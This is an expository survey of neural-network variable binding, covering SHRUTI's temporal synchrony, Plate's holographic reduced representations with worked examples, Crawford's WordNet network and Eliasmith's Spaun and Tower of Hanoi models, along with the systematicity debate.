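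In 1999 Shastri and three colleagues described a way to encode schemas and reactive plans in a connectionist network. A reactive plan specifies in advance how to respond to each situation, so a network can carry it out without comparing possible futures. SHRUTI therefore demonstrated symbolic inference but not planning.

### The published debate

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Shastri and Ajjanagadde's paper in 1993 with 30 commentaries and a reply. Several commentators criticized the model's biology. The neuroscientist Walter Freeman called periodic oscillations of this kind biologically implausible, although the 1990 report had cited his work on the sense of smell as evidence that the brain uses phase. Ichiro Tsuda argued that this kind of binding needed chaotic oscillations to be plausible, while Gary Strong defended "phase logic" as biologically relevant. Others questioned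 the choice of logic. David Touretzky and Scott Fahlman asked whether first-order logic should be neurally plausible at all, and Graeme Hirst and Dekai Wu objected that not all reflexive reasoning is deductive.

Trent Lange and Michael Dyer had built a rival network, ROBIN, which gives every entity a permanent numerical signature and passes it from role to role. In *Parallel reasoning in structured connectionist networks* (1996), they agreed that reflexive reasoning requires parallel inference and that synchrony provides it for an important but limited class of rules. But they argued that SHRUTI would run out of phases and that its bindings lacked semantic content.

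Shastri replied in *Temporal synchrony, dynamic bindings, and Shruti* (1996) that they had misunderstood what counts as an entity, and that the available phases were enough. For example, Tweety, Tweety the canary and Tweety the bird all share one phase. A phase also works like a temporary signature that the network can reuse for something else in the next episode. The 1990 report had also argued against permanent signatures because units would have to store and compare long strings of digits, while a unit in SHRUTI only has to detect whether two pulses coincide.

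These replies answer the objection that the network has too few phases for a short story about a handful of characters, but they don't help with a problem that involves 20 people at once. Shastri suggested that a larger system could consist of several modules, each with its own set of phases, but the modules would then have to translate bindings from one set to another.

In *Shruti's Ontology is Representational*, Bonatti (1996) raised the question that Fodor and Pylyshyn had put to connectionists in general. Bonatti argued that SHRUTI is heavily committed to the view that the mind works with mental representations, and that this commitment is clearest when one considers how to extend the model to human deduction. Shastri accepted part of this but described the model as representational and "nonclassical". It only passes pulses along links, without using a general inference procedure or rewriting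 expressions.

SHRUTI has a mechanism for some of the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded. If it can represent that John loves Mary, it can also represent that Mary loves John, because any entity can fire in phase with any role. But the mechanism applies only to the entities that fill roles. Each rule has its own links, so a network could infer that owners can sell what they own and still lack the links for a rule of the same form about renting.

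### A test with people

Sougné (1996), in *A Connectionist Model of Reflective Reasoning Using Temporal Properties of Node Firing*, extended the approach to slower, deliberate reasoning and tested a prediction. More phases should mean more confusion between them, so people should reason more slowly and make more mistakes. Thirty people each learned one of two rules:

- If Tom gives Gus a candy, he has given Lawrence a candy too.
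- If Tom gives Gus a candy, he has stolen money from Mary.

Sougné's model needs six phases for the first rule and eight for the second. Participants then saw four statements, one at a time, each affirming or denying one half of their rule, and said what followed from each. Sougné counted a person's answers as consistent if they fitted a reading of the rule as either "if" or "if and only if". Significantly more people in the six-phase group gave consistent answers. Their average response time was 4.9 seconds, compared with 6.5 seconds in the other group.

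Sougné recognised that the consistency measure might just reflect the difficulty of the task, and added response times as further evidence. But the same objection applies to response times, because the second rule adds another verb and another object, so on almost any theory it is harder to remember.

The experiment also tests Sougné's model more than it tests SHRUTI. Sougné's model assigns phases to verbs and to "yes" as well as to people and things. SHRUTI assigns phases only to entities, so it would need four phases for the first rule (Tom, the candy, Gus and Lawrence) and five for the second, both within its limits.

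In a second experiment, participants read four statements about who was in love with whom and had to say whose love was returned. In one version, the four people formed two mutual couples, and 92% of participants answered correctly, in an average of 3.9 seconds. In the other, only some of the love was mutual, and 66% answered correctly, in an average of 10.3 seconds. Both versions use "is in love with" four times and involve four people, so a fixed limit on copies of a predicate can't explain the difference. Sougné suggested that people compress the easier set into a summary. The model in that paper couldn't hold two facts about the same predicate. *Variable Oscillation Frequencies for Solving the Problem of Multiple Instantiation* (Sougné, 1997) proposed removing this restriction by letting units fire at different rates.

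### Synchrony in the brain

SHRUTI's timing parameters come from experiments on vision. In the late 1980s, two groups of researchers found that neurons in the visual cortex of cats responded to a stimulus by firing in synchrony, at 35 to 80 cycles per second. The neurons usually fired within 3 milliseconds of one another, sometimes synchronised within one or two cycles, and could stay synchronised for several hundred milliseconds. These figures suit the model well. *Does Time Help to Understand Consciousness?* (1999) reported that synchrony in the primary visual cortex, not the average level of activity, matched which signals were selected for perception.

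Later experiments weakened the case that the brain binds features by synchrony. In 2004, Pieter Roelfsema, Victor Lamme and Henk Spekreijse recorded from the primary visual cortex of monkeys that had to group the parts of a contour, and found that synchrony was unrelated to the grouping. In a 2023 article on the binding problem, Roelfsema argued that neurons bind features by raising their firing rates together, and that they don't need to oscillate or synchronise.

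Even the favourable results concern the features of things an animal sees. They don't show that neurons for a role such as "owner" fire in step with neurons for a particular person, or that such a pattern moves from one role to another during an inference. The brain might use synchrony for vision and something else for reasoning. This matters less for the question of what networks can do, because a network on a computer can bind variables by synchrony whether or not the brain does.

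### Oscillating units that learn

Recent work has made oscillating units trainable. It starts from a model that the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto developed for things that fall into a common rhythm. Each unit *i* has a phase θᵢ, which changes according to

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here ωᵢ is the unit's own frequency, and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from unit *j*. A positive Jᵢⱼ pulls the phase of unit *i* towards that of unit *j*, and a negative Jᵢⱼ pushes it away.

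In *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2025) generalised the phase to a direction in a higher-dimensional space and trained the connections by backpropagation. In images, units that responded to the same object tended to point in similar directions, so the network separated objects without being trained on labels for them. The network learned to group by synchrony, whereas in SHRUTI an outside process sets the initial phases.

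They also trained a network on Sudoku. It solved all the test puzzles that resembled its training data and about 90% of a harder set with fewer digits filled in. For the harder set, they reached that figure by letting the units interact for more steps than in training, starting the process several times from random states, and keeping the result with the lowest energy, much as a Hopfield network settles into its best state.

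The result shows that synchronising units can learn to satisfy many constraints at once, even on problems harder than those in training. But every Sudoku has the same 81 cells and nine digits, so 729 propositional atoms, one for each digit in each cell, can describe any solution. Solving a Sudoku doesn't require a network to bind a new person to the role of recipient and carry that binding over to the role of owner, which SHRUTI does through links built by a designer.

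## Semantic pointers: building structured expressions from vectors

SHRUTI binds Mary to the role of recipient by making two units fire at the same moment. The Semantic Pointer Architecture (SPA), developed by Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo, represents every concept as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. It binds Mary to the role by calculating a new vector, "Mary as recipient", from the vectors for Mary and the role. Groups of simulated spiking neurons represent these vectors in their activity.

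*Introduction to the Semantic Pointer Architecture*, part of the documentation for the group's Nengo simulation software, explains the name by comparison with a pointer in a computer program, which is a short address that leads to a larger body of data. A semantic pointer also leads to more information than it contains, but unlike an address, it has some meaning of its own because related concepts can have similar vectors.

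### Multiplying roles by fillers

The method descends from Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, which began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. To bind a filler to a role, Smolensky multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. If Mary is (1, 2) and recipient is (3, 1), the binding is a table of four products:

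| | 3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3 | 1 |
| **2** | 6 | 2 |

This table is the tensor product of the two vectors. A whole fact is the sum of the tables for its bindings. If no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, a network can recover every filler exactly.

Adding two facts together can still mix them up. Smolensky's example uses two-letter strings, with first and second position as the roles. The strings *ax* and *by* have the same sum as *ay* and *bx*, since both pairs put *a* and *b* first and *x* and *y* second. SHRUTI has the same problem with two facts about one predicate. The remedy here is to bind each fact to another role before adding, but each extra binding multiplies the size of the table. With vectors of 512 numbers, one binding takes 262,144 units and a binding inside a binding takes about 134 million.

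Crawford (2014), in *Biologically Plausible, Human-scale Knowledge Representation*, estimated that the tensor product would need about 12.5 billion neurons, or a quarter of the human cortex, to represent the sentence "Bill believes that Max is larger than Eve", even if eight numbers are enough to tell the most basic concepts apart.

### A product of fixed length

Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, solved the problem of size by compressing the table. Adding up its entries along the diagonals turns D × D numbers back into D. This operation is circular convolution:

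(x ⊛ y)(j) = Σ x(k) × y(j − k)

The sum runs over all D values of k. Positions count from 0 and wrap around, so position −1 is the last one. As before, a fact is a sum of bindings:

t = recipient ⊛ Mary + giver ⊛ John

To find the recipient, the network convolves t with an approximate inverse of the role vector. The approximate inverse, written with a star, keeps the first number in place and reverses the order of the rest:

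x\*(j) = x(−j)

t ⊛ recipient\* ≈ Mary + noise

Four dimensions are enough to show the steps. Let

recipient = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5)

Mary = (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0)

The first number of the binding is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1, and the whole of it is

recipient ⊛ Mary = (0.1, 0.7, 0.7, −0.1)

The approximate inverse of recipient is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Convolving it with the binding gives (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), which is exactly Mary. The recovery is exact because recipient is what Plate calls a unitary vector, meaning that its approximate inverse is also its exact inverse. With an ordinary random vector, the result would already contain some noise. Most vectors have an exact inverse too, but it tends to amplify any other noise in the sum, so Plate and Crawford both prefer the approximate one.

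Now add John as the giver:

giver = (0, 1, 0, 0)

John = (0, 0, 0.8, −0.6)

giver ⊛ John = (−0.6, 0, 0, 0.8)

t = (−0.5, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7)

Unbinding the recipient from this sum gives

t ⊛ recipient\* = (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) + (−0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) = (0.1, 1.3, 0.1, 0.1)

The second vector in the middle is noise. It is what remains of John's binding after convolution with the inverse of the wrong role.

The vector t has as many numbers as Mary, so it can also be a filler. Plate represents "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" by binding the vector for "Mark ate the fish" to the object role of "cause". Because x ⊛ y equals y ⊛ x, the agent of the object can look the same as the object of the agent in a nested sentence. To prevent this, Plate either gives each verb its own role vectors or shuffles the numbers of the left and right vectors differently before convolving them.

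### Cleaning up the result

A noisy vector is of little use for further steps, so these systems need a clean-up memory. This memory stores every vector in the system's vocabulary and replaces a noisy result with the nearest one. The usual measure of nearness is the dot product, which multiplies matching numbers and adds the results. In the example, (0.1, 1.3, 0.1, 0.1) has a dot product of 0.86 with Mary and 0.02 with John, so the memory returns Mary.

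Querying for the giver, however, produces (0.7, 0.7, 0.7, −0.5), which scores 0.98 with Mary and 0.86 with John, so the memory returns Mary, the wrong person. Four dimensions leave too little room for vectors to differ. With hundreds of dimensions, two random vectors almost always have a dot product near 0, and the noise doesn't resemble anything in the memory.

Plate tested this with vectors of 512 numbers. When the query was who ate the fish, Mark scored 0.62, John 0.47 and Paul 0.41. The other men scored so high because Plate had built all the people from shared features. For "John ate", which has no object, the best candidate for the object scored only 0.07, so a low threshold can detect an empty role. Extracting Mark directly from the sentence about hunger was riskier, because Mark scored 0.27 and Paul 0.23. Extracting the inner sentence, cleaning it up and then extracting Mark is safer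 but takes an additional step.

Plate also worked out how many dimensions a given load requires. Suppose a vector stores k pairs from a vocabulary of m items, and q is the acceptable probability of making any error in reading them all out. Then the number of dimensions is roughly

D = 4.5 (k + 0.7) ln(m / 30q⁴)

For three pairs, 1,000 items and an error probability of one in 1,000, this gives about 520 dimensions. Using six pairs instead raises the number to about 940, while keeping three pairs and expanding the vocabulary to 100,000 items raises it only to about 595. A vector can therefore hold only a few bindings at a time, though the items in them can come from a very large vocabulary.

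### A dictionary in 2.5 million neurons

Crawford, Gingerich and Eliasmith (2015), in the journal version of Crawford's thesis, used these vectors to encode the main relations in WordNet, a database of English words. Its 117,659 entries are concepts linked by relations such as "is a kind of" and "is a member of".

In the thesis, each concept has two vectors of 512 numbers. One is a random identifier, and the other is a semantic pointer that stores the concept's relations:

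dog = kind ⊛ canine-ID + member ⊛ pack-ID

To retrieve the category that "dog" belongs to, the network unbinds "kind" and gets a noisy version of canine's identifier. The clean-up memory then returns canine's semantic pointer, which the network can query next. After 13 such steps, the chain from "dog" ends at "entity". The identifiers are necessary because WordNet contains loops, and a concept in a loop would otherwise have to be part of its own definition.

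Crawford took the figure of 512 dimensions from earlier work and used random samples to show why it is enough. Of the sizes tested, from 32 to 512 dimensions, only 512 clearly separated right answers from the best-matching of 100,000 wrong ones for concepts with up to seven relations.

The network has 2,506,980 neurons, and 94% of them belong to the clean-up memory, which gives each concept its own group of 20. It performed as follows:

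| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Follow one relation | 99.2% |
| Decide whether one concept lies above another in the hierarchy | 98.5% |
| Find a word in a sentence | 97.2% |
| Find a word in a clause inside a sentence | 96.2% |

The correct answer to half the hierarchy questions was yes, so guessing would score 50% on that task. A version of the algorithm without neurons scored between 94% and 99%, so using spiking neurons did not reduce accuracy. But the neurons performed only the individual look-ups in a chain of reasoning. An ordinary program outside the network fed each answer back in as the next query, compared it with the target and decided when to stop.

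### How neurons carry and multiply vectors

The weights come from the Neural Engineering Framework, a set of methods for making groups of spiking neurons represent vectors and compute with them. Each neuron *i* has a preferred direction, e(i), and fires most when the input vector x points that way:

a(i) = G(e(i) · x)

Here a(i) is the neuron's activity and G describes how it turns input into spikes. To read the vector back, the framework adds up the activities, each multiplied by a decoding vector d(i):

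x ≈ Σ a(i) × d(i)

The designer finds the decoding vectors by least squares, which minimises the average squared error over the possible inputs. Choosing different decoding vectors gives an estimate of a function of x, such as the square of each number, from the same activity. If a second group of neurons is to represent that function, the weight from neuron *i* in the first group to neuron *j* in the second is

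w(i, j) = e(j) · d(i)

The weight is large when neuron *i*'s contribution to the answer points in neuron *j*'s preferred direction. The squared error is inversely proportional to the number of neurons, so a designer can increase precision by adding neurons.

A Fourier transform rewrites a vector as a mixture of frequencies, so that convolving two vectors only requires multiplying their components at each frequency. The transform consists of weighted sums, so ordinary connections can compute it. In Crawford's network, 51,400 neurons hold the transforms of both inputs. The group's decoding vectors produce the products, and its outgoing weights reverse the transform. The approximate inverse only reorders a vector's numbers, so the incoming weights can include that too.

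### Can binding be learned?

A designer normally solves for all these weights before the network runs, as Crawford did. Separate experiments provide evidence that neurons can learn to bind. In *Biological cognition*, a draft chapter of *How to Build a Brain*, Eliasmith describes a learning rule by Trevor Bekolay that changes a connection according to precise spike timing and an error signal from elsewhere in the network. In the simplest demonstration, one group of neurons learns to copy a number from another. Eliasmith reports that the rule can also learn circular convolution, and Crawford cites an earlier spiking network that learned it.

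These experiments show that binding doesn't depend on weights calculated outside the network. But computing the error signal for binding requires the correct product. For copying, a circuit can compare its output with its input, whereas for convolution the designer has to supply the correct answers. The neurons therefore learn an operation the designer chose rather than developing one themselves.

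Plate proposed learning good vectors for the items while keeping the method of binding the same. A network can include convolution as a fixed step and still adjust everything around it by backpropagation, because errors pass back through the convolution easily.

### The cost of other schemes

Crawford also estimated how much cortex, out of a total of about 2,500 square centimetres, various methods of binding would need:

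| Method | Task | Cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Synchrony with a unit for each possible fact | Relations between two nouns, with 1,500 nouns and 500 verbs | More than all of it |
| Mesh binding | Simple sentences from 60,000 words | 480 cm² |
| Tensor products | A sentence inside a sentence | 625 cm² |
| Semantic pointers | The WordNet network | 0.15 cm² |

The first row describes LISA and DORA, two models of reasoning by analogy. Crawford attributes the figure in that row to the unit for each fact, not to synchrony itself, so the figure doesn't apply to SHRUTI, which adds one unit for each new entity. Mesh binding connects words to roles through a grid of temporary switches.

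The comparison isn't quite even, because Crawford allows the rival schemes 100 neurons per unit but gives the clean-up memory only 20 per concept. With 20 neurons per unit, mesh binding would still need 96 square centimetres, so the ranking doesn't change. The estimate for tensor products is more doubtful because it assumes that the sentence contains Eve's whole definition, down to her being a person and therefore a mammal. Crawford's own sentences contain only identifiers, and the memory supplies the definitions afterwards. A tensor network with the same kind of memory would be much smaller, though its size would still multiply with each level of nesting.

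### Do the vectors have parts?

Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity in terms of the parts of a representation. Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, replied to Smolensky that tensor products have no parts of the right kind. Anyone who writes down "John loves Mary" also writes down "Mary", so a process can respond to that word. A vector for the whole sentence may not contain the vector for Mary anywhere. The sum in the worked example is (−0.5, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7), and those four activities are all the network contains. We can calculate that the vector for Mary went into them, but on this view something that exists only in a calculation can't cause anything.

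Like Fodor and Pylyshyn, they wanted a theory from which systematicity follows as a matter of law, so an example of a systematic tensor network wasn't enough for them.

Smolensky answered by separating two levels of description. At one level, the vectors encode symbolic trees, which explain what the system can represent. At the other, the network's processes act on the activity of individual units, and rules for manipulating symbols describe these processes only approximately. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, rejected this too, arguing that trees with no causal role can't explain anything. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, defended the two levels. Hadley disputed the demand for a law and doubted that any existing connectionist system could meet it. Symbolic systems don't automatically meet it either, since grammars can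 be unsystematic, as Goodale and Mascarenhas conceded.

The causal objection is strongest for a sum that is only stored in memory. Once a network has unbound the recipient and cleaned up the result, the vector for Mary is physically present in the activity of a group of neurons and drives the next step. Crawford's network does this at every look-up.

Eliasmith's group accepts that its vectors lack classical parts and regards this as an advantage. The University of Waterloo's *Semantic Pointer Architecture* page describes semantic pointers as symbol-like structures in a subsymbolic system. Crawford calls them non-classical because compression loses information, so unbinding recovers the parts only approximately, whereas tensor products keep them intact. Crawford's second reason is that a network can use the vectors without taking them apart. In Plate's simulation, for example, "John saw the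 fish" had a similarity of 0.71 to "John saw Mark" but only 0.33 to "The fish saw John", which contains the same words.

The second reason doesn't distinguish semantic pointers from tensor products, which Crawford counts as classical, because both preserve similarity, as Plate points out. The WordNet network also makes little use of similarity. Its identifiers are random, and it restores an exact vector after every step, so in that task it works much like a symbolic program with noise within each step.

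Rosenbloom (2023), in *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis*, tries to end the dispute by redefining "symbol". Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's hypothesis was that a physical symbol system has what is necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action. Their symbols combine into expressions and can refer to things. Rosenbloom requires only that a symbol be an atom, containing no smaller symbols, and distinct from other atoms. A symbol may also carry a number, which makes it a hybrid symbol.

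By this definition, each unit in an ordinary feedforward network is a hybrid symbol whose number is its activity. A link is a structure of two such symbols that has a weight as its number and refers to the process of multiplying by that weight. Rosenbloom therefore proposes that hybrid symbol systems are necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action, and counts the successes of neural networks as evidence.

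The definition is broad enough to include the network in which "John gives Mary a book" and "Mary gives John a book" switch on the same four units. Rosenbloom acknowledges that networks differ in how far they can compose their symbols, and the binding problem is about that difference. His symbols are also at a different level from Eliasmith's. For Rosenbloom, each of the 512 numbers in the vector for Mary belongs to a separate symbol, whereas in the Semantic Pointer Architecture only the whole vector stands for Mary.

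## Spaun and related models: applying rules and plans in spiking neurons

In Crawford's WordNet network, neurons looked up each relation, but an ordinary program outside the network selected the next query and determined when to stop. Other models from Eliasmith's group also use neurons for this control, through a model of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that neuroscientists widely believe selects actions. In these models, an action is often internal, such as copying a vector from one memory to another.

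### How the network picks a rule

In *Symbolic Reasoning in Spiking Neurons*, Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith (2010) joined three simulated brain regions in a loop. The cortex holds vectors that describe the current state. The basal ganglia compare this state with each rule's condition and select the rule that fits best. The thalamus then sends signals back to the cortex that change the vectors held there. In a typical rule, if one area holds vector *a* and another holds vector *b*, the network puts *c* in a third area and copies the contents of a fourth into a fifth.

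The connections into the basal ganglia compute each rule's utility, which is the dot product of the current state and the rule's condition. *Dynamic Behaviour of a Spiking Model of Action Selection in the Basal Ganglia*, by Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith, explains how the circuit finds the rule with the highest utility. The output neurons of the basal ganglia normally inhibit every action in the thalamus, so the circuit selects a rule by silencing the output neurons for that rule.

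Suppose three rules have utilities of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5. One pathway excites every output by half the sum of the utilities, which is 0.8. Another inhibits each output by the utility of its own rule:

0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5

0.8 − 0.8 = 0

0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3

Only the second output drops to 0, so only the second rule takes effect. The external globus pallidus, another part of the basal ganglia, adjusts the circuit to the overall level of the utilities. Without this adjustment, if all the utilities were high, such as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, every output would stay above 0 and no rule would take effect. Kevin Gurney, Tony Prescott and Peter Redgrave designed this circuit in 2001, and Stewart and his colleagues replaced each of its units with 20 spiking neurons.

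To measure how long a cycle takes, they gave the network a chain of rules of the form "if A, then B; if B, then C". If A, B and C stand for one, two and three, this is a simple form of counting:

1. A group of 5,000 cortical neurons holds the vector for "one".
2. The rule "if one, then two" gets the highest utility.
3. Its output in the basal ganglia stops firing. This takes about 14 milliseconds if the rule has a clear lead, and about 38 if another rule is almost as good.
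4. The thalamic neurons for this rule, now free to fire, drive the cortex to the vector for "two".
5. The rule "if two, then three" now fits best, and the next cycle begins.

The whole cycle takes 34 to 44 milliseconds, or 59 to 73 milliseconds for rules that copy a vector from one area to another. Psychologists' rule-based models usually assume 50 milliseconds for every rule. Stewart and colleagues didn't adjust any parameter to get these times, which depend mainly on how long the effects of each neurotransmitter last. In rats, the output neurons of the basal ganglia stop firing 14 to 17 milliseconds after a similar input, which is close to the time in the third step.

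### Eight tasks in one network

*A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith et al., 2012) describes Spaun (Semantic Pointer Architecture Unified Network), a model of about 2.5 million simulated neurons that combines this mechanism with vision, memory and movement. Spaun receives images of 28 by 28 pixels, each shown for 150 milliseconds and separated by blanks of the same length, and writes its answers with a simulated arm. Its visual system compresses an image of a digit, and further connections turn the result into the vector for a concept such as "two". Spaun stores a list as a sum of bindings between digits and positions. For example, the list 4, 3 becomes FOUR ⊛ P1 + THREE ⊛ P2, where ⊛ is the circular convolution that Plate used for binding.

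An experimenter starts a task by showing Spaun the letter A and the number of the task. In task 1, Spaun has to recognise a handwritten digit. It sees A, 1, an opening bracket, the digit and a question mark. Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith (2012), in *Spaun*, list the rules for this task:

- If the input is A, put a question mark in the area that records the current task.
- If that area holds a question mark, copy the input into it.
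- If the input is an opening bracket, start copying what follows into working memory.
- If the input is a question mark and the task is 1, send the contents of working memory to the motor system.

In Task 0, Spaun copies a digit in its original handwriting. This needs only one more rule, which sends the visual information to the arm by a different route. The modellers defined five movements for drawing each digit and solved for the weights that link them to five matching images. Given a new image, Spaun blends these movements, so it can draw a 2 with or without a loop.

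The model can do all eight tasks in any order without being changed between them. But the rules for all eight are in its connections from the start, and the experimenter's signal only determines which rules apply.

| Task | Spaun | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a digit in the same handwriting | Preserves features such as loops and slant | None given |
| Recognise a digit | 94% correct | People: about 98% |
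| Find the most rewarding of three options | Learns from rewards and adapts when they change | None given |
| Repeat a list | Best on the first and last items | 17 of 22 human averages fall within the model's 95% confidence intervals |
| Add by counting | 419 ms per count | People: 344 ± 135 ms |
| Say which digit is in a given position, or where a given digit is | Answers both kinds of question | None; yields a new prediction |
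| Complete a pattern such as 0 0 7 4 → 7 4 | About 2 seconds | Similar to people |
| Continue "1 2 3; 5 6 7; 3 4 ?" | 88% "match-adjusted" success | People: 89% |

Some of these comparisons are loose. Spaun's digit recognition was tested on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, but the human score comes from a report on a different set, the USPS database. The human score of 89% in the last row covers only five of the 36 problems in a standard test, the ones that use only this kind of rule. People also choose their answer from a printed set, where guessing would score 13%, whereas Spaun writes its own. The comparison for lists is better because Eliasmith built 40 versions of the model for each list length, with randomly varied neurons, to represent a population of people.

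Adding by counting requires several internal steps before Spaun moves its arm. To add 3 to 4, it uses three working memories:

| Current number | Counts made | Counts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |

When the second memory matches the third, Spaun writes 7. Each count takes 419 milliseconds, in which time the basal ganglia could select about six or seven copying rules one after another. The total time rises in proportion to the number of counts, as it does in people.

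### Finding a rule from examples

In the last two tasks, Spaun has to find a pattern that nobody has stated. Stewart and colleagues give the method for the first of them. If V1 becomes V2 in an example, Spaun estimates the transformation T between them with

T = V2 ⊛ V1\*

where the star marks the approximate inverse. It averages T over the examples and convolves the average with a new vector to get the answer.

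Eliasmith describes the number series in words, but the same method shows how a network can solve it:

1. From 1 and 2, the network computes TWO ⊛ ONE\*.
2. It does the same for 2 and 3 and, in the second row, for 5 and 6 and for 6 and 7.
3. It averages the four results to get T.
4. It computes FOUR ⊛ T, finds that the nearest digit is 5, and writes it.

The calculation is easier to follow with a simplified code in which each digit is a vector of nine 0s and a single 1. Counting from 0, the 1 is in position 1 for the digit 1, position 2 for the digit 2 and so on. Convolving two of these vectors adds the positions of their 1s, and convolving one with the inverse of another subtracts them. All four pairs give a T with its 1 in position 1. Convolving this T with the vector for 4 moves the 1 from position 4 to position 5, giving the vector for 5.

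The method works only if the vectors already encode the order of the numbers. If the digits had unrelated random vectors, TWO ⊛ ONE\* would describe only the step from 1 to 2, and averaging it with three equally specific results wouldn't help with the step from 4. The examples only determine which regularity the network uses, in this case that each number is one more than the last.

The shorter pattern task comes from the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley, who argued that it requires a network to create a variable quickly. People learn that the right response to "biffle biffle rose zarple" is "rose zarple", and likewise with "frog" or "dog" in place of "rose". They can then respond correctly to "biffle biffle quoggie zarple". Spaun's version uses digits. Given 0 0 7 4 → 7 4 and 0 0 2 4 → 2 4, it has to produce the response to 0 0 1 4.

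Multiplying out V2 ⊛ V1\* shows where the variable is. Part of the result is approximately

P1 ⊛ P3\* + P2 ⊛ P4\*

This moves whatever is in third place to first place, and whatever is in fourth place to second. It doesn't contain 7, 2 or any other digit. The full result also has terms that contain digits, but those involving the changing third digit differ between examples, so averaging weakens them. Spaun can therefore apply the pattern to a digit that was not in the examples, without changing any weights.

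This is good evidence that fixed weights can support a newly formed rule. It doesn't quite match Hadley's example, because people have never heard the word "quoggie", whereas Spaun already has a vector for every digit and would first need a vector for any new symbol.

Spaun's method is a simplified version of one that Daniel Rasmussen and Eliasmith published in 2011. They built a neural model of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people work out the rules behind a grid of figures and choose the missing one. The number series has the same structure as some of those problems, but Spaun sees only digits, so it doesn't have to discover which features of a complex figure matter.

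### Planning in the Tower of Hanoi

None of Spaun's eight tasks requires planning. The group's evidence for planning comes from a separate model by Stewart and Eliasmith, described in *Neural Cognitive Modelling*, that solves the Tower of Hanoi. The aim of this puzzle is to move disks of different sizes between three pegs, one at a time, until they reach a target position, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

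The model follows a strategy that Herbert Simon described in 1975:

1. Find the largest disk that isn't where it should be, and set the goal of moving it there.
2. Look at the next smaller disk. If it is on the peg that the larger disk has to leave or the one it has to reach, set the goal of moving it to the third peg.
3. Continue in this way down to the smallest disk, which can always move.
4. After each move, return to the goal for the next larger disk.

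Suppose four disks have to move from peg A to peg C. Disk 4, the largest, must go to C, so disk 3 must go to B, disk 2 to C and disk 1 to B. The model works out all four goals before it moves any disk.

Three cortical areas hold the disk the model is attending to, the disk it wants to move and the intended destination. The older goals go into a memory as bindings between disks and pegs:

V = D4 ⊛ C + D3 ⊛ B + D2 ⊛ C

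To recall the goal for disk 3, the model computes V ⊛ D3\*, which is approximately B. Without the bindings, the sum wouldn't show which disk goes to which peg. A model with no goal memory could still solve the puzzle, but it would have to rebuild its plan after every move.

The model also uses vectors to find the third peg by adding A, B and C and subtracting the two pegs to avoid. Stewart and Eliasmith write that it subtracts the locations of the disk to be moved and the disk in the way. This works when the two disks are on different pegs, but both start on A, and A + B + C − A − A leaves B and C equally likely. Subtracting the location and destination of the disk to be moved would leave only B, so the published description probably contains a slip.

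Stewart and Eliasmith turned the strategy into 19 rules and implemented them with 150,640 spiking neurons. The model can solve the puzzle from any valid starting position to any valid target. It occasionally makes mistakes but recovers from them. It doesn't have Spaun's eye and arm, so a program outside the neurons supplies the disks' locations and reads off the moves.

The Hanoi model plans in the full sense, because it works back from a goal and chooses a series of moves before making the first one. SHRUTI couldn't cancel a fact that an action had made false. The Hanoi model largely avoids this problem because it receives the disks' current locations as new input after a move instead of inferring them.

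Moving four disks takes 15 moves. Stewart and Eliasmith compared the model's pauses with data from skilled people, using only attempts without mistakes. Simon's strategy requires a new set of goals before moves 1, 5, 9 and 13, and the pauses are long at those points. The model's times roughly match the human ones. Only one free parameter, the strength of the input to the goal memory, affects these times, and the other parameters come from measurements of neurons. A symbolic model by Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton fits the human data extremely well, but it needs additional rules of thumb, such as putting disk 1 back on disk 2 whenever disk 2 has moved. The rough match is therefore some evidence that neurons could run this kind of strategy at a human pace, but little evidence about whether people use these 19 rules.

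### What the modellers supplied

Kotseruba and Tsotsos's favourable verdict on the Semantic Pointer Architecture holds up well for networks that people build. These models bind variables, apply rules, form new rules from examples and plan, all in simulated neurons whose timing can be compared with a brain's. But the verdict applies to the models as a family, because the network that plans can't recognise digits or complete patterns, and the network that does both has no rules for planning.

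These models provide less evidence about learning. Stewart and colleagues derived all the weights in their version of Spaun mathematically, so they had to decide what each connection should compute. They also chose the vocabulary, the memories and the rules. For the Tower of Hanoi, they even gave the model a strategy, which Simon had already described.

Three parts of Spaun do involve learning. Its visual system is adapted from a deep belief network, which learns to represent images from examples, and its 94% accuracy on digits is for images outside the training data. In the pattern tasks, Spaun finds transformations but holds them only in its neural activity. In the task with three options, rewards change the connection weights while the model runs.

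Stewart, Bekolay and Eliasmith (2012), in *Learning to select actions with spiking neurons in the basal ganglia*, describe how this last kind of learning works. A reward signal, modelled on the neurotransmitter dopamine, changes the connections from the cortex to the basal ganglia that determine the utility of each action. The model's choices and the firing of its neurons agreed well with data from animals doing a similar task. This learning can teach a network when to use an action it already has, such as copying a vector from one memory to another, but it doesn't create the action.

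Eliasmith and his co-authors reply that every part of Spaun could be learned in the traditional way, including by a biologically plausible rule based on spikes, but that calculating the weights was more efficient. They add that learning everything in advance wouldn't explain how a brain with many functions can keep learning while it operates, which they see as the harder question. In Spaun, learning about rewards didn't impair performance on the other seven tasks. They consider this a minimal demonstration, but one that a single-task model couldn't provide.

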